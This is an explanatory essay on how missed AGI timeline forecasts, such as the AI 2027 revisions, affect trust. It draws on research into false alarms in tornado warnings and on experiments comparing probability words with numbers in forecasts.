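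In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the overall grade to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. Some of the improvement may come from a change in method. They dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, on which they had done badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on schedule, so the net effect on the grade is unclear.

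They admitted to several new misses. In the story, China's government had brought together the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but as far as they could tell this had not happened. Anthropic and OpenAI also had not reached the level of security that the story gave its leading company. They called their forecast of public attention to AI their "biggest predictive error".

### How critics and the press treated the revisions

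In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario and that his median was around 2030. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, had called the scenario fiction rather than science when it came out. He responded to Kokotajlo's update in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, writing that "we have been building our world around a fantasy". He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having taken the scenario seriously.

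Krishnan is one of the few people known to have complained of being misled by an AGI forecast. But he worked for an administration that already opposed strict AI rules, so the revision may have given him an argument without changing his mind. Kokotajlo had changed his forecast, but the prediction of AGI in 2027 had not yet failed, because the scenario's decisive events were still more than a year away.

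More articles followed in January 2026. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end. Several newspapers confused the most likely year with the median and attributed the date on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although the site said it used Lifland's assumptions. Some also implied that the authors had been confident of 2027.

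The authors were partly responsible for the confusion, since they had not displayed their old medians prominently. But an expert delaying the end of the world also makes a better news story than a two-year change in an expert's median. Readers who saw only the headline would think a firm prediction had failed and not know that the authors' dates had been moving earlier for years before that.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

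Whether a prediction came true can depend entirely on how its terms are defined, as in the September 2026 argument over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. The Spanish newspaper Expansión ran an article titled "AGI has arrived", in which Marcus disputed the claim.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness allows a fair comparison between companies. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. A system could solve every puzzle and still be unable to run a research project or do a lawyer's job.

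A puzzle score cannot show that Astra meets the Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition of AGI, which covers nearly all non-physical professional work. Astra would also fail to meet Metaculus' definition if it lacked the required skill with robots. But someone who had predicted "AGI in 2026" without defining it could cite the 99.9% as success, while a critic could use the 62.7% to argue that the prediction was premature.

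Critics of the 99.9% figure have a good argument that AI hasn't mastered the test, but their argument doesn't show that progress has been slow. Even with the standard harness, the best score rose from about 0.5% in March to more than 60% six months later.

### How experts explain their misses

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock analyzed about 28,000 forecasts by 284 specialists in politics and economics and studied how experts react to their own mistakes. He asked some of them in advance how much particular outcomes should change their minds. They generally changed their beliefs by about as much as they had said when the outcomes supported their views, but by much less when the outcomes went against them.

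Some experts whose predictions had failed said that the event had almost happened or would still happen later. Others said that a condition of the forecast had not held, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that they had made the safer mistake. Tetlock did not think all these explanations were false, but he was suspicious because experts used them so one-sidedly. They often said they had almost been right after a prediction failed, but rarely said they had almost been wrong after one succeeded.

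Amodei's explanation fits this pattern fairly well. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of "the code", and after the deadline he defended a narrower claim about many teams at Anthropic and some other companies. The prediction would have been much less striking if he had limited it that way from the start.

The claim that "it will still happen later" is harder to judge for *AI 2027*, because its authors' grading method assumes something close to it. A grade of 65% means that events are moving at about two-thirds of the story's speed. If AI later stopped improving, or improved in a way that never led to automated research, the early grades would look much the same. The authors also ask whether events are moving in a different direction altogether, but a percentage can't show that.

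They came closest to the "almost right" defense when discussing their biggest error, which was in predicting public attention to AI. Their chosen survey showed no increase, but AI seemed more prominent than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They may be right, but they do not seem to have looked as hard for reasons to doubt their success in predicting revenue.

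In August, the AI Futures Project added the condition that nobody slows AI development down. This condition is legitimate for predictions made after August, because the group announced it before knowing the outcome, but it can't excuse earlier ones. The group admitted that its earlier documents had implied that it was allowing for slowdowns, when some of the authors had assumed there would be none, and it edited the documents to match the new condition.

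Kokotajlo and Lifland differed from Tetlock's typical expert in the most important respect, though. They moved their dates substantially later when progress was slower than expected, and earlier again when it sped up. They also admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen assumptions that confirmed their existing views. Musk seems closer to Tetlock's typical expert, since he missed a date for AI smarter than any human and then gave a new one that was again only a year or two away.

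### Did skeptics lose trust when they were wrong?

No survey seems to have measured whether people trust skeptics less when AI improves faster than the skeptics expected, and there are few signs that they do. Expansión, for example, still asked Marcus for his opinion of Astra in September 2026. He is not an ideal test case, however, because he was right to doubt several of the boldest predictions, including Musk's.

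The researchers who thought AI would not write simple Python until 2027 made a clearer mistake, but they were anonymous survey respondents, so no individual's reputation suffered. Their mistake also drew little attention. When a company leader predicts AGI by 2027, journalists can write an article at the end of 2027, but nobody notes the day when AI becomes able to do something earlier than a survey predicted.

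Many people probably also underestimated how fast AI would develop. In a Quinnipiac poll, a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. People who made this mistake themselves have less reason to blame experts for it.

Tetlock found that the experts most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident than the others, and he argued that audiences seldom check experts' track records. If he is right, confident skeptics can keep their standing after failed predictions as easily as confident enthusiasts can.

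Some skeptics have put their predictions on record so that they can be checked later. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which calls *AI 2027* "way off", predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research already counts against that prediction, although people could disagree about what qualifies as "meaningfully".

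## Do false alarms make people stop listening?

People usually keep listening after false alarms. Those who have experienced many seem to respond a little less to the next warning, but most still respond. Nearly all the evidence comes from weather warnings, because no study seems to have followed the same people before and after a forecast about AI missed its date.

A false alarm is a warning of something that does not happen. The cry-wolf effect, named after the Aesop fable, occurs when earlier false alarms make people less likely to trust or respond to warnings.

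### How forecasters count false alarms

The US National Weather Service counts one of its tornado warnings as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms.

Suppose a county receives eight tornado warnings and a tornado follows two of them. The other six are false alarms, so the false-alarm ratio is 6/8, or 75%, which is about the national average. If two more tornadoes struck without warning, forecasters would have missed half of the county's four tornadoes, but the ratio would still be 75%.

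Forecasters can lower the false alarm ratio by warning only when they are surer, but then they miss more tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have raised their threshold for a warning without becoming more skillful.

A warning can be useful even when the false alarm ratio is high. A one in four chance of a tornado is a good reason to go to the basement, even though the tornado probably won't come. Mackie compares warnings to fire insurance in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing for University College London's Warning Research Centre. Buying insurance is not a mistake just because the house never burns down.

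### Experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory by threatening people with painful shocks and then canceling them. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984) that every false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy. But his participants had little besides the experimenter's word to go on, whereas someone who hears a tornado siren can look at the sky or call a neighbor.

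A larger and more recent experiment found a much weaker effect than the fable suggests. In July 2020, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel had 2,000 British residents play ten rounds of a game, each representing one season (*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, 2023). In every round, participants had 500 points, worth £5, and saw a forecast giving the chance of extreme weather. The forecast included a warning if the chance was 60% or more. Participants then stated the most they would pay for protection, knowing they would lose all 500 points if extreme weather struck and they were unprotected. At the end, the computer picked one season to count for real money and drew a random price for protection, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

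The researchers assigned each participant to one of three forecasting systems without saying how accurate it was. In the first nine rounds, about a quarter of the accurate system's warnings were false alarms. A second system overstated the danger, and nearly six in ten of its warnings were false. A third understated the danger and often failed to warn of extreme weather. In the tenth round, everyone received an accurate forecast.

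Among participants who received a warning in that last round, those who had used the accurate system offered an average of 330 points for protection, and those who had experienced many false alarms offered 305. The difference is about 8%, or 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. Participants who had experienced many false alarms were clearly still listening, since they offered only 170 points when there was no warning.

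Participants may even have listened too much. The exaggerating system's warnings preceded extreme weather only about 43% of the time, compared with about 72% for the accurate system. A participant who knew these odds and wanted only the most points on average would have offered about 145 points less under the exaggerating system. The actual difference was 25 points. Nine rounds are too few to learn the odds exactly, and many people will give up points for safety, but participants still seem to have trusted the system more than its record justified.

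False alarms in the first three rounds lowered the final offers about as much as those in the last three. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues conclude that people do not regain trust in a warning once they have lost it. This is a strong conclusion from an experiment that took ten minutes on average. They also had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is less reliable than their main result.

In another experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide on a series of winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but participants paid a large penalty if they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salting on nights that stayed above freezing. They found a moderate cry-wolf effect when false alarms were very common, but lowering the false-alarm rate slightly did not make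 people follow the advice significantly more often.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues later said this experiment agrees with their finding of a cry-wolf effect, while Lim, Liu and Egnoto cited it in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) as evidence that there is none. Both readings have some basis, because the result depends on whether one compares very different false-alarm rates or similar ones.

### Tornado warnings

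Tornadoes appear to kill and injure more people in areas where a larger share of warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes that struck different parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004. They estimated that raising an area's false-alarm ratio by one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between areas, increased expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those years reduced deaths by 4–11%.

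Simmons and Sutter controlled for other influences on casualties, including how strong the tornadoes were and how early the warnings came, but they did not observe how people responded to warnings. The higher death toll in places with many false alarms may be due to residents ignoring warnings, or to some other difference between places that the analysis did not fully capture.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) measured trust directly in a large regional survey. People who thought their local warnings were often wrong trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado warning. The researchers also compared the answers with official records and found that people's impressions of accuracy depended partly on how accurate their local warnings had been. These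 results follow the sequence in the fable, although the survey recorded only what people said they would do.

Trainor and colleagues asked instead about a warning or tornado that had just occurred. Between 2008 and 2010 they interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 weather events, completing the calls for each event within a month. Residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. They estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

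Trainor and colleagues describe this as the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behavior, but they urge caution. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of residents in the sampled places. More seriously, the 804 respondents lived in only 17 places, so the study had at most 17 false-alarm ratios to compare. If residents of a few places with high ratios took tornadoes less seriously for some other reason, the result would look the same.

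Lim and colleagues did not find the same link in a larger sample. In the summer of 2016, they surveyed 4,162 people online in twelve southeastern states, deliberately including many residents of mobile homes, who are at particular risk in a tornado. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a respondent's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether the respondent had acted after a warning.

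Respondents thought about 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false alarms, while the actual average for their counties was about 87%. Almost a third lived in counties where every warning over the previous five years had been false. Perhaps the cry-wolf effect is weak partly because people do not keep track of how many warnings are false.

### Why the tornado studies disagree

The four tornado studies measured different things:

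| Study | What it measured | Link with the actual ratio | Link with perceived false alarms or errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries | More casualties | Not measured |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Response to an imaginary warning | Only through perceptions | Less trust, weaker response |
| Trainor and colleagues | Action during a recent event | Less action | None |
| Lim and colleagues | Action after a past warning | None | More action |

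Chance differences in sampling probably don't fully explain the disagreement about actual false alarm ratios. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the effect Trainor and colleagues found lies well outside Lim and colleagues' margin of error. But the earlier study compared only 17 places, so its result is less certain than its statistics suggest. The later study also has weaknesses, since respondents were recalling warnings that could have been long past, and most of their counties had such high ratios that there were few areas with reliable warnings for comparison.

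Places with many false alarms also differ from other places in ways that matter during a tornado. The Southeast has many short-lived tornadoes, which raise concerns about false alarms, and many mobile homes, which offer little protection. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. The main advantage of experiments is that they avoid this problem by assigning false alarms to people at random.

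Perceived false alarm ratios have a different problem, because a person's behavior can affect their opinion of the warnings. Someone who did nothing during the last warning may justify it by saying that warnings are usually wrong, which would link perceived false alarms to less action. Someone who takes every warning seriously may notice more of the false ones, which would link perceived false alarms to more action. Both probably occur, which could explain why surveys of perceptions have found opposite results.

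People also disagree with forecasters and with each other about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define one, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of them accused forecasters of lying. About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

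Part of the gap between the perceived 39% and the actual 87% may therefore come from near misses. A family that watches a funnel cloud pass overhead may think the warning was right, even if the National Weather Service records a false alarm. A correct warning may also feel like a false alarm to a family that took shelter unnecessarily. Before October 2007, warnings covered whole counties, as *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* explains, so many people were under a warning when the tornado was a safe distance away. Forecasters still counted those warnings as correct.

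A small fall in trust may also make people delay acting instead of refusing to act. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, 58% of respondents said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. But 38% said they would second-guess future warnings, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Some respondents must therefore have said both that they would listen more and that they would look for more information first. These people might spend the few minutes they have checking the news, and asking them only whether they eventually acted would not reveal the delay.

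### How far AGI forecasts resemble tornado warnings

A tornado warning covers a small area, proves right or wrong quickly, and comes from one public agency. An AGI forecast concerns the whole world, may take years to resolve, and comes from one of many rival forecasters, who often do not define AGI. Some of these differences should weaken the cry-wolf effect for AGI, and others should strengthen it.

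People probably notice fewer missed AGI forecasts than false tornado alarms. In the counties that Lim and colleagues studied, residents had received an average of about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years and could see that most of the tornadoes never came, yet they greatly underestimated the number of false alarms. Most people have heard far fewer AGI dates and are unlikely to remember who predicted what. They learn about the misses largely from what journalists cover, as with the revisions to *AI 2027*.

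Vague definitions of AGI should also weaken the false-alarm effect, because some listeners will count a doubtful case as nearly right. They may be just as generous about a tornado warning if the tornado weakens just before it reaches the town. But the sky may be clear after a false tornado warning, while AI will probably have improved visibly by the time a deadline passes, which protects forecasters' reputations whether or not they deserve it.

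Distrust that only delays a response is also less dangerous with AGI forecasts than with tornado warnings. Spending ten minutes checking a tornado warning can be fatal, but someone who hears that AGI is three years away can spend a month reading about it and lose very little.

A missed AGI date should damage trust in a company leader more than a false alarm damages trust in a weather forecaster, if people react to the forecaster's motives as well as the error. The National Weather Service does not profit from its warnings, yet a third of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed described false alarms as warnings without good cause. AI companies do profit from their forecasts, and most Americans already distrust the companies' leaders, so more people will probably see a missed date as dishonest.

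AGI forecasters also cannot rebuild trust with a success. About a quarter of tornado warnings come true, and people already know that tornadoes exist. Until AGI arrives, every forecast that it will come by a certain date is either wrong or still open. Forecasters can earn some credit with narrower predictions, such as how much code AI will write, but only among people who follow those predictions closely.

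Acting on an AGI forecast can also require a much larger sacrifice than acting on a tornado warning. For a family, a tornado warning usually means a short time in the basement, and many people do not even go. The time adds up nationally. Between 1996 and 2004, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings, which *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* values at $2.7 billion. Preparing for AGI could mean giving up a career or, for a government, halting a profitable industry. People need to be more confident before they take such steps, so a small loss of trust could change more decisions than it would with tornado warnings.

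A false alarm can also cause more resentment if people gave up a lot in response. People surveyed by Lim and colleagues reported much more relief and gratitude after a false tornado warning than during a warning, and no more anger. A student who left medical school because of a prediction that AGI would replace doctors by 2027 would probably feel less gratitude and more resentment.

Having many forecasters could either limit or increase the loss of trust from missed predictions. Listeners who can tell the forecasters apart may stop believing Elon Musk and still trust those on Metaculus. But people who hear only that "experts" predict AGI may count every miss against all of them, and misses will be frequent with so many forecasters. The tornado studies don't show which reaction is more common, because they concern warnings from a single agency.

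Two warnings of rare disasters had stakes closer to those of AGI forecasts. In January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and the government took 38 minutes to send a correction. In a later study that Nautilus describes, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more prepared to take precautions next time.

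In July 2020, a siren and recorded voice in Carnation, Washington, a town of about 2,000 people, wrongly announced that the dam upstream had failed. Residents rushed to evacuate and jammed the road with cars. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody coming. One resident said she would now wait to learn whether an alarm was real. If the mayor's account is typical of the town, people can stop responding after a few false alarms, even when the danger is a 30-foot wave.

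But in both cases someone set off an alarm by accident, so they are weak evidence of how people judge an honest forecast of an uncertain event. Mackie also distinguishes single false alarms from repeated ones, and says in *False Alarms and Near Misses* that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. AGI forecasters can explain their misses too, as the AI Futures Project has done at length. But an explanation from a company that profits from its forecasts may sound like an excuse.

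Forecasts can also fail by coming too late, and those failures seem to have the opposite effect. In the last round of the British experiment, participants whose system had often failed to warn them offered more for protection. They offered 349 points after a warning and 202 without one, compared with 330 and 170 among participants with the accurate system. The nearest equivalent in AI is progress that arrives earlier than experts expected. People might prepare more if they noticed such misses. But the participants saw on the screen whenever a season had been extreme, whereas early progress in AI is seldom reported as a failed forecast.

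## Does the wording of a forecast change what a miss costs?

Wording matters most when something happens that the forecaster called improbable. A forecaster who gave it "a 20% chance" loses less credibility than one who called it "unlikely". When a forecaster calls an event likely and it doesn't happen, the loss of credibility seems to be about the same whether the forecast used words or numbers. Most missed AGI predictions are wrong because AGI didn't arrive by the predicted date, so giving a numerical probability may protect forecasters less than they hope.

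### When something unlikely happens

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2018), Jenkins, Harris and Lark had 291 online participants read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist in the story estimated how likely the lava was to flow 3.5 kilometers, and each participant saw one of four wordings: "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Participants rated from 1 to 5 how knowledgeable the expert seemed and how far they trusted the expert to give complete and unbiased information, and the researchers averaged the two ratings into a credibility score. Participants then learned that the lava had flowed farther than 3.5 kilometers and rated the expert again.

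The expert lost credibility in all four versions, even though the forecast had allowed for this outcome. The loss was largest with "unlikely" alone and smallest with "20% likelihood" alone. Adding the number in brackets after the word did not help much, and the expert still lost significantly more credibility than with the number alone. The wording explained about 8% of the variation in lost credibility, which psychologists usually consider a moderate effect.

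In a second experiment, with 243 people and a story about a flood or a forest fire, "unlikely" again did worst, and "10–30% likelihood" did about as well as "20% likelihood". A third, with 246 people, compared only numbers and found no clear difference between 20%, 15–25% and 10–30%. In that experiment, among participants who were less good with numbers, the expert's score fell by 0.62 points in the flood story and 1.07 in the fire story, out of a possible four.

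An earlier study by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, which Jenkins and colleagues cite, found that giving a range protected forecasters of a terrorist attack better than giving a single percentage, so it is unclear whether ranges give extra protection. These were also ranges of probability, and the results may not apply to date ranges such as "2028 to 2035".

The wording had no overall effect on what participants said they would do. After the unexpected eruption, they leaned more toward evacuating the city next time, whichever wording they had read. After the flood or fire, they said they would pay more to insure £5,000 worth of belongings, with average increases of £85 to £188 across groups. They trusted the expert less but took the danger more seriously, much like the British participants who paid more for protection after a forecasting system had failed to warn them.

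### Why "unlikely" and "20%" differ

Psychologists use the term directionality to describe whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening or to it not happening. A doctor who says a drug is unlikely to work seems to be advising against it, while one who says it has a 20% chance of working seems to offer some hope. If the drug works, the first doctor looks more mistaken, even if both meant the same odds.

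A simpler explanation is that people prefer numbers. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested the two explanations by including forecasts that turned out well. If people prefer numbers, a forecaster who uses them should seem more credible whatever happens. If directionality is the reason, a forecaster who said "unlikely" should seem more credible than one who said "20%" when the event does not happen.

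In one study, 258 Americans and Canadians imagined consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser called a large rise "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it about a 20% or 70% chance. Participants imagined following the advice, learned whether the stock had risen or fallen, and judged the adviser's accuracy, trustworthiness, and share of the credit or blame. A repeat with 601 people, using 25% and 75%, gave the same pattern.

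| The adviser's forecast of a large rise | What the stock did | Which adviser seemed more credible |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable | Rose | The one who gave a number |
| Improbable | Fell | The one who said "unlikely" |
| Probable | Rose | No clear difference |
| Probable | Fell | No clear difference |

The differences in the first two rows were fairly large. When the stock rose against the forecast, the adviser who gave a number led by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. When it fell, the adviser who said "unlikely" led by 0.80 and 0.46. The last row agrees with Jenkins, Harris and Lark's earlier *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), in which giving a number protected the forecaster only when the stated probability was low.

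Collins and Mandel also argue that people judge advisers mainly by whether the advice they seemed to give turned out well, and hardly at all by how accurate the probability was. Their data can't fully support the claim about accuracy, because advisers who used numbers in the repeat experiment said either 25% or 75%. Their error was therefore always 25 or 75 percentage points, depending only on whether the more likely outcome happened. The experiment didn't test whether people would punish a failed 90% forecast more than a failed 60% one.

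It is also uncertain what participants thought "unlikely" meant. When asked for a percentage, they answered 48% on average. In other studies, people completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km" with distances beyond any that had occurred, as if the word meant "never". Some of Collins and Mandel's participants may have given the chance that the stock would *not* rise, which would pull the average toward the middle. If so, Collins and Mandel have weaker evidence than it seems for ruling out that "unlikely" simply sounded more certain than "25%".

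A follow-up only partly supports directionality. In *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, Jenkins and Harris (2018) gave 436 people flood forecasts in different words. When a probable flood did not happen, experts who had said there was a "good chance" of it lost more credibility than those who had said it was "not entirely definite". But people in a pilot study had taken "good chance" to mean 80% and "not entirely definite" to mean 70%, so the first group may have lost more credibility simply because they made a stronger claim. When an improbable flood did happen, experts who had called it "doubtful" lost no more credibility than those who had said there was a "small chance", although directionality predicts they would. Jenkins and Harris suggest that "small chance" is ambiguous and can also sound like a reason not to expect the flood.

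### Do people dislike uncertain forecasts?

Forecasters may avoid probabilities because they fear sounding weak. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) examined this fear in 11 studies, in which 4,806 participants received advice and then predicted an uncertain event. *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (Chicago Booth Review, 2020) gives sports examples from the studies. Some advisers said the Chicago Cubs would win that day's baseball game, and others gave them a 57% chance. Some advisers began with "I am not sure".

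Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of those who gave a probability or a range of scores. When they had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice was uncertain. An adviser can therefore sound confident while giving an uncertain forecast. However, participants disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably". According to INSEAD Knowledge, they also liked probabilities near 50% less than those such as 73% or 85%. This is awkward for AGI forecasters because a median date is a 50% forecast.

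Later work mostly agrees. In all but one of their studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people tended to follow a numerical estimate more often if it came with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who think carefully see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is very certain.

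Everyone knows that a baseball team can lose, and a wrong guess about a game does little harm. People may be less patient with uncertainty when a forecast could lead to their workplace closing. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) describes five survey experiments about projections of the COVID-19 epidemic, run in May and June 2020 with more than 6,000 Americans. HealthExec reports that giving a range of estimates instead of a single number lowered support for basing policy on science. Messages that made the worst case sound nearly inevitable were more persuasive, at least at first.

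One of the five experiments examined what happens when scientists reverse their conclusions. Kreps and Kriner conclude that reversals may cancel some of the support that overconfident messages gain, or even reduce trust in science. Kriner told Dolan (2020), in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, that overconfident messages "can rally public support in the short term" but may do harm later, when new data contradict them. He and Kreps recommend admitting uncertainty from the start. Their advice is sensible, but the claim that it preserves long-term trust is partly a guess, because all their surveys took place within two months.

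Climate research suggests that the kind of uncertainty matters too. Scientists who give a likely range for a prediction may gain credibility with the public, but Jon Krosnick of Stanford, quoted by PreventionWeb, says they may lose that gain if they add that nobody can quantify the full consequences. Careful AGI forecasters usually have to admit both kinds of uncertainty, since they are unsure of the date and even less sure of what would follow.

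AGI forecasts resemble the pandemic projections more than the baseball advice. Acting on them could cost a great deal, and people with something to lose will look for weaknesses in them. The public therefore may not welcome uncertainty about AGI, even though sports fans accept it in baseball advice.

### From a probability to a reported failure

None of these experiments concerned AGI, so applying their results to AGI is an inference. A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2031, and 75% by the end of 2040. The remaining 25% covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives.

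An interviewer asks for a single date, and the forecaster gives the median, 2031. This is accurate, but a forecaster who was almost certain that AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2033 could give the same answer.

The headline reads "AGI will arrive in 2031, expert says". The forecaster gave 2030 and 2031 a combined 20% chance, or roughly 10% each, and so thought the headline was about 90% likely to be wrong. "By 2031" would have been closer to the forecast, but it would still have presented a 50% chance as a certainty. The headline writer may not have meant to mislead. A 50% chance makes a less interesting headline, and the forecaster had already left out most of the uncertainty by answering with one year. Many readers similarly took the title of *AI 2027* as a firm date.

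If 2031 ends without AGI, newspapers can report that the prediction failed. The forecaster can reply that the forecast gave only a 50% chance, but readers who never saw that number may take this for an excuse. Even if the forecaster has learned nothing else, the median will move to the end of 2040, because half of the probability remaining after 2031 falls before 2041. A journalist could then report that the expert has delayed AGI by nine years, although the only new information is that it hasn't arrived yet.

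The wording of the original forecast may not matter much by then. In the experiments, when an event that the forecaster had called probable didn't happen, the forecaster lost about as much credibility with "70%" as with "likely". A forecaster could also mention the chance that the event won't happen, for example by saying that there is an even chance that AGI will *not* have arrived by the end of 2031. Directionality suggests that the forecaster would then lose less credibility after a miss. This wording would also be harder to shorten into a promise.

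Who reports the failure may matter as much as the wording. When Kreps and Kriner showed people a quote from Andrew Cuomo, New York's Democratic governor, playing down COVID-19 forecasts, support for using the models fell by 13%. Criticism from Republicans had little effect, probably because people expected it. By the same logic, if a forecaster known for predicting early AGI announces a later date, that could reduce trust in such forecasts more than another article by a well-known skeptic would.

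Using numbers has different effects for people who think AGI is unlikely. Someone who gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 will have favored the correct outcome if it doesn't arrive, but may get less credit than someone who called it unlikely, because listeners may have taken the 20% as a warning to expect AGI. If AGI does arrive by then, the person who said "unlikely" will probably lose more credibility. Skeptics who care about their reputation therefore have more reason to use numbers than enthusiasts do, at least if they think they might be wrong.

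### Hedged or bold?

A bold AGI forecast gets more attention than a hedged one, but it can damage the forecaster's credibility if the date passes without AGI. Hedging reduces that risk, but people may then ignore the forecast, which is a problem for forecasters who want them to prepare.

The best argument for bold forecasts is that a warning is useless if nobody notices it. The experiments probably understate this advantage, because participants had to read whatever forecast the researchers gave them. Outside the laboratory, a careful estimate competes for attention with other news, including bolder forecasts. Also, if AGI arrives in 2028 and is as dangerous as some forecasters fear, the credibility they saved for the 2030s by being cautious will be of little use.

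The argument from timing is weaker for forecasters who are unsure of the date. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 should expect to still be trying to persuade people in 2030. Announcing AGI by 2029 as a fact would hurt that effort unless AGI arrived by then, which the forecaster thinks is unlikely. It would also mislead people about what the forecaster believes, and some might give up a career because of it. A forecaster who is 90% sure can make a bold prediction without misleading people in this way.

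A hedged forecast helps people decide how much to prepare, and the forecaster can defend it afterward without changing its meaning. But forecasters deserve no credit for a hedge so vague that no outcome could prove it wrong, such as "AGI could arrive by 2030". Even when a hedge is precise, a government that does not want to regulate AI can treat a 30% chance of AGI as permission to wait.

The dilemma is less severe if forecasters are precise about the date and firm about what to do. "There is a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, and governments should prepare now" combines an honest probability with a clear recommendation. Gaertig and Simmons' results suggest that people would not think less of the speaker for giving the number. Such a statement would probably attract less attention than a flat prediction.

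It would not remove the risk to the forecaster's credibility either. If Collins and Mandel are right that people judge advisers by how their advice turned out, and AGI has not arrived by 2030, preparing for it will look like a mistake, even though the forecaster thought it would probably not arrive by then. Forecasters should explain beforehand why the preparations are worth making even if AGI comes late, because the explanation will be less convincing after a miss.

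## Do people change their minds when told that AGI is near?

Giving people a date for the arrival of advanced AI seems to change their minds very little. In what may be the only experiment to vary the date, Americans who read that AI would replace workers in two years were not clearly more worried than those who read that it would take 36 years. General warnings about AI raise concern a little. Forecasters who debated AI's dangers for eight weeks hardly changed their views, although a larger panel raised its expectations somewhat over nine months as AI improved. Americans have become more negative about AI, but the polls can't show whether forecasts, hacking incidents or layoffs were responsible.

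### Three dates for the same event

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, and rated their worry about job loss. They also gave their views on policies such as limiting automation, funding retraining and introducing a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

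According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these policies. Menon and Zhang also compared all three groups that had read a forecast, taken together, with the group that had not. The forecast readers were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but they did not want different policies.

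UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes people as a little more anxious when the timeline was shorter. This conflicts with both the abstract and the release's own more detailed description of the results, in which only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss.

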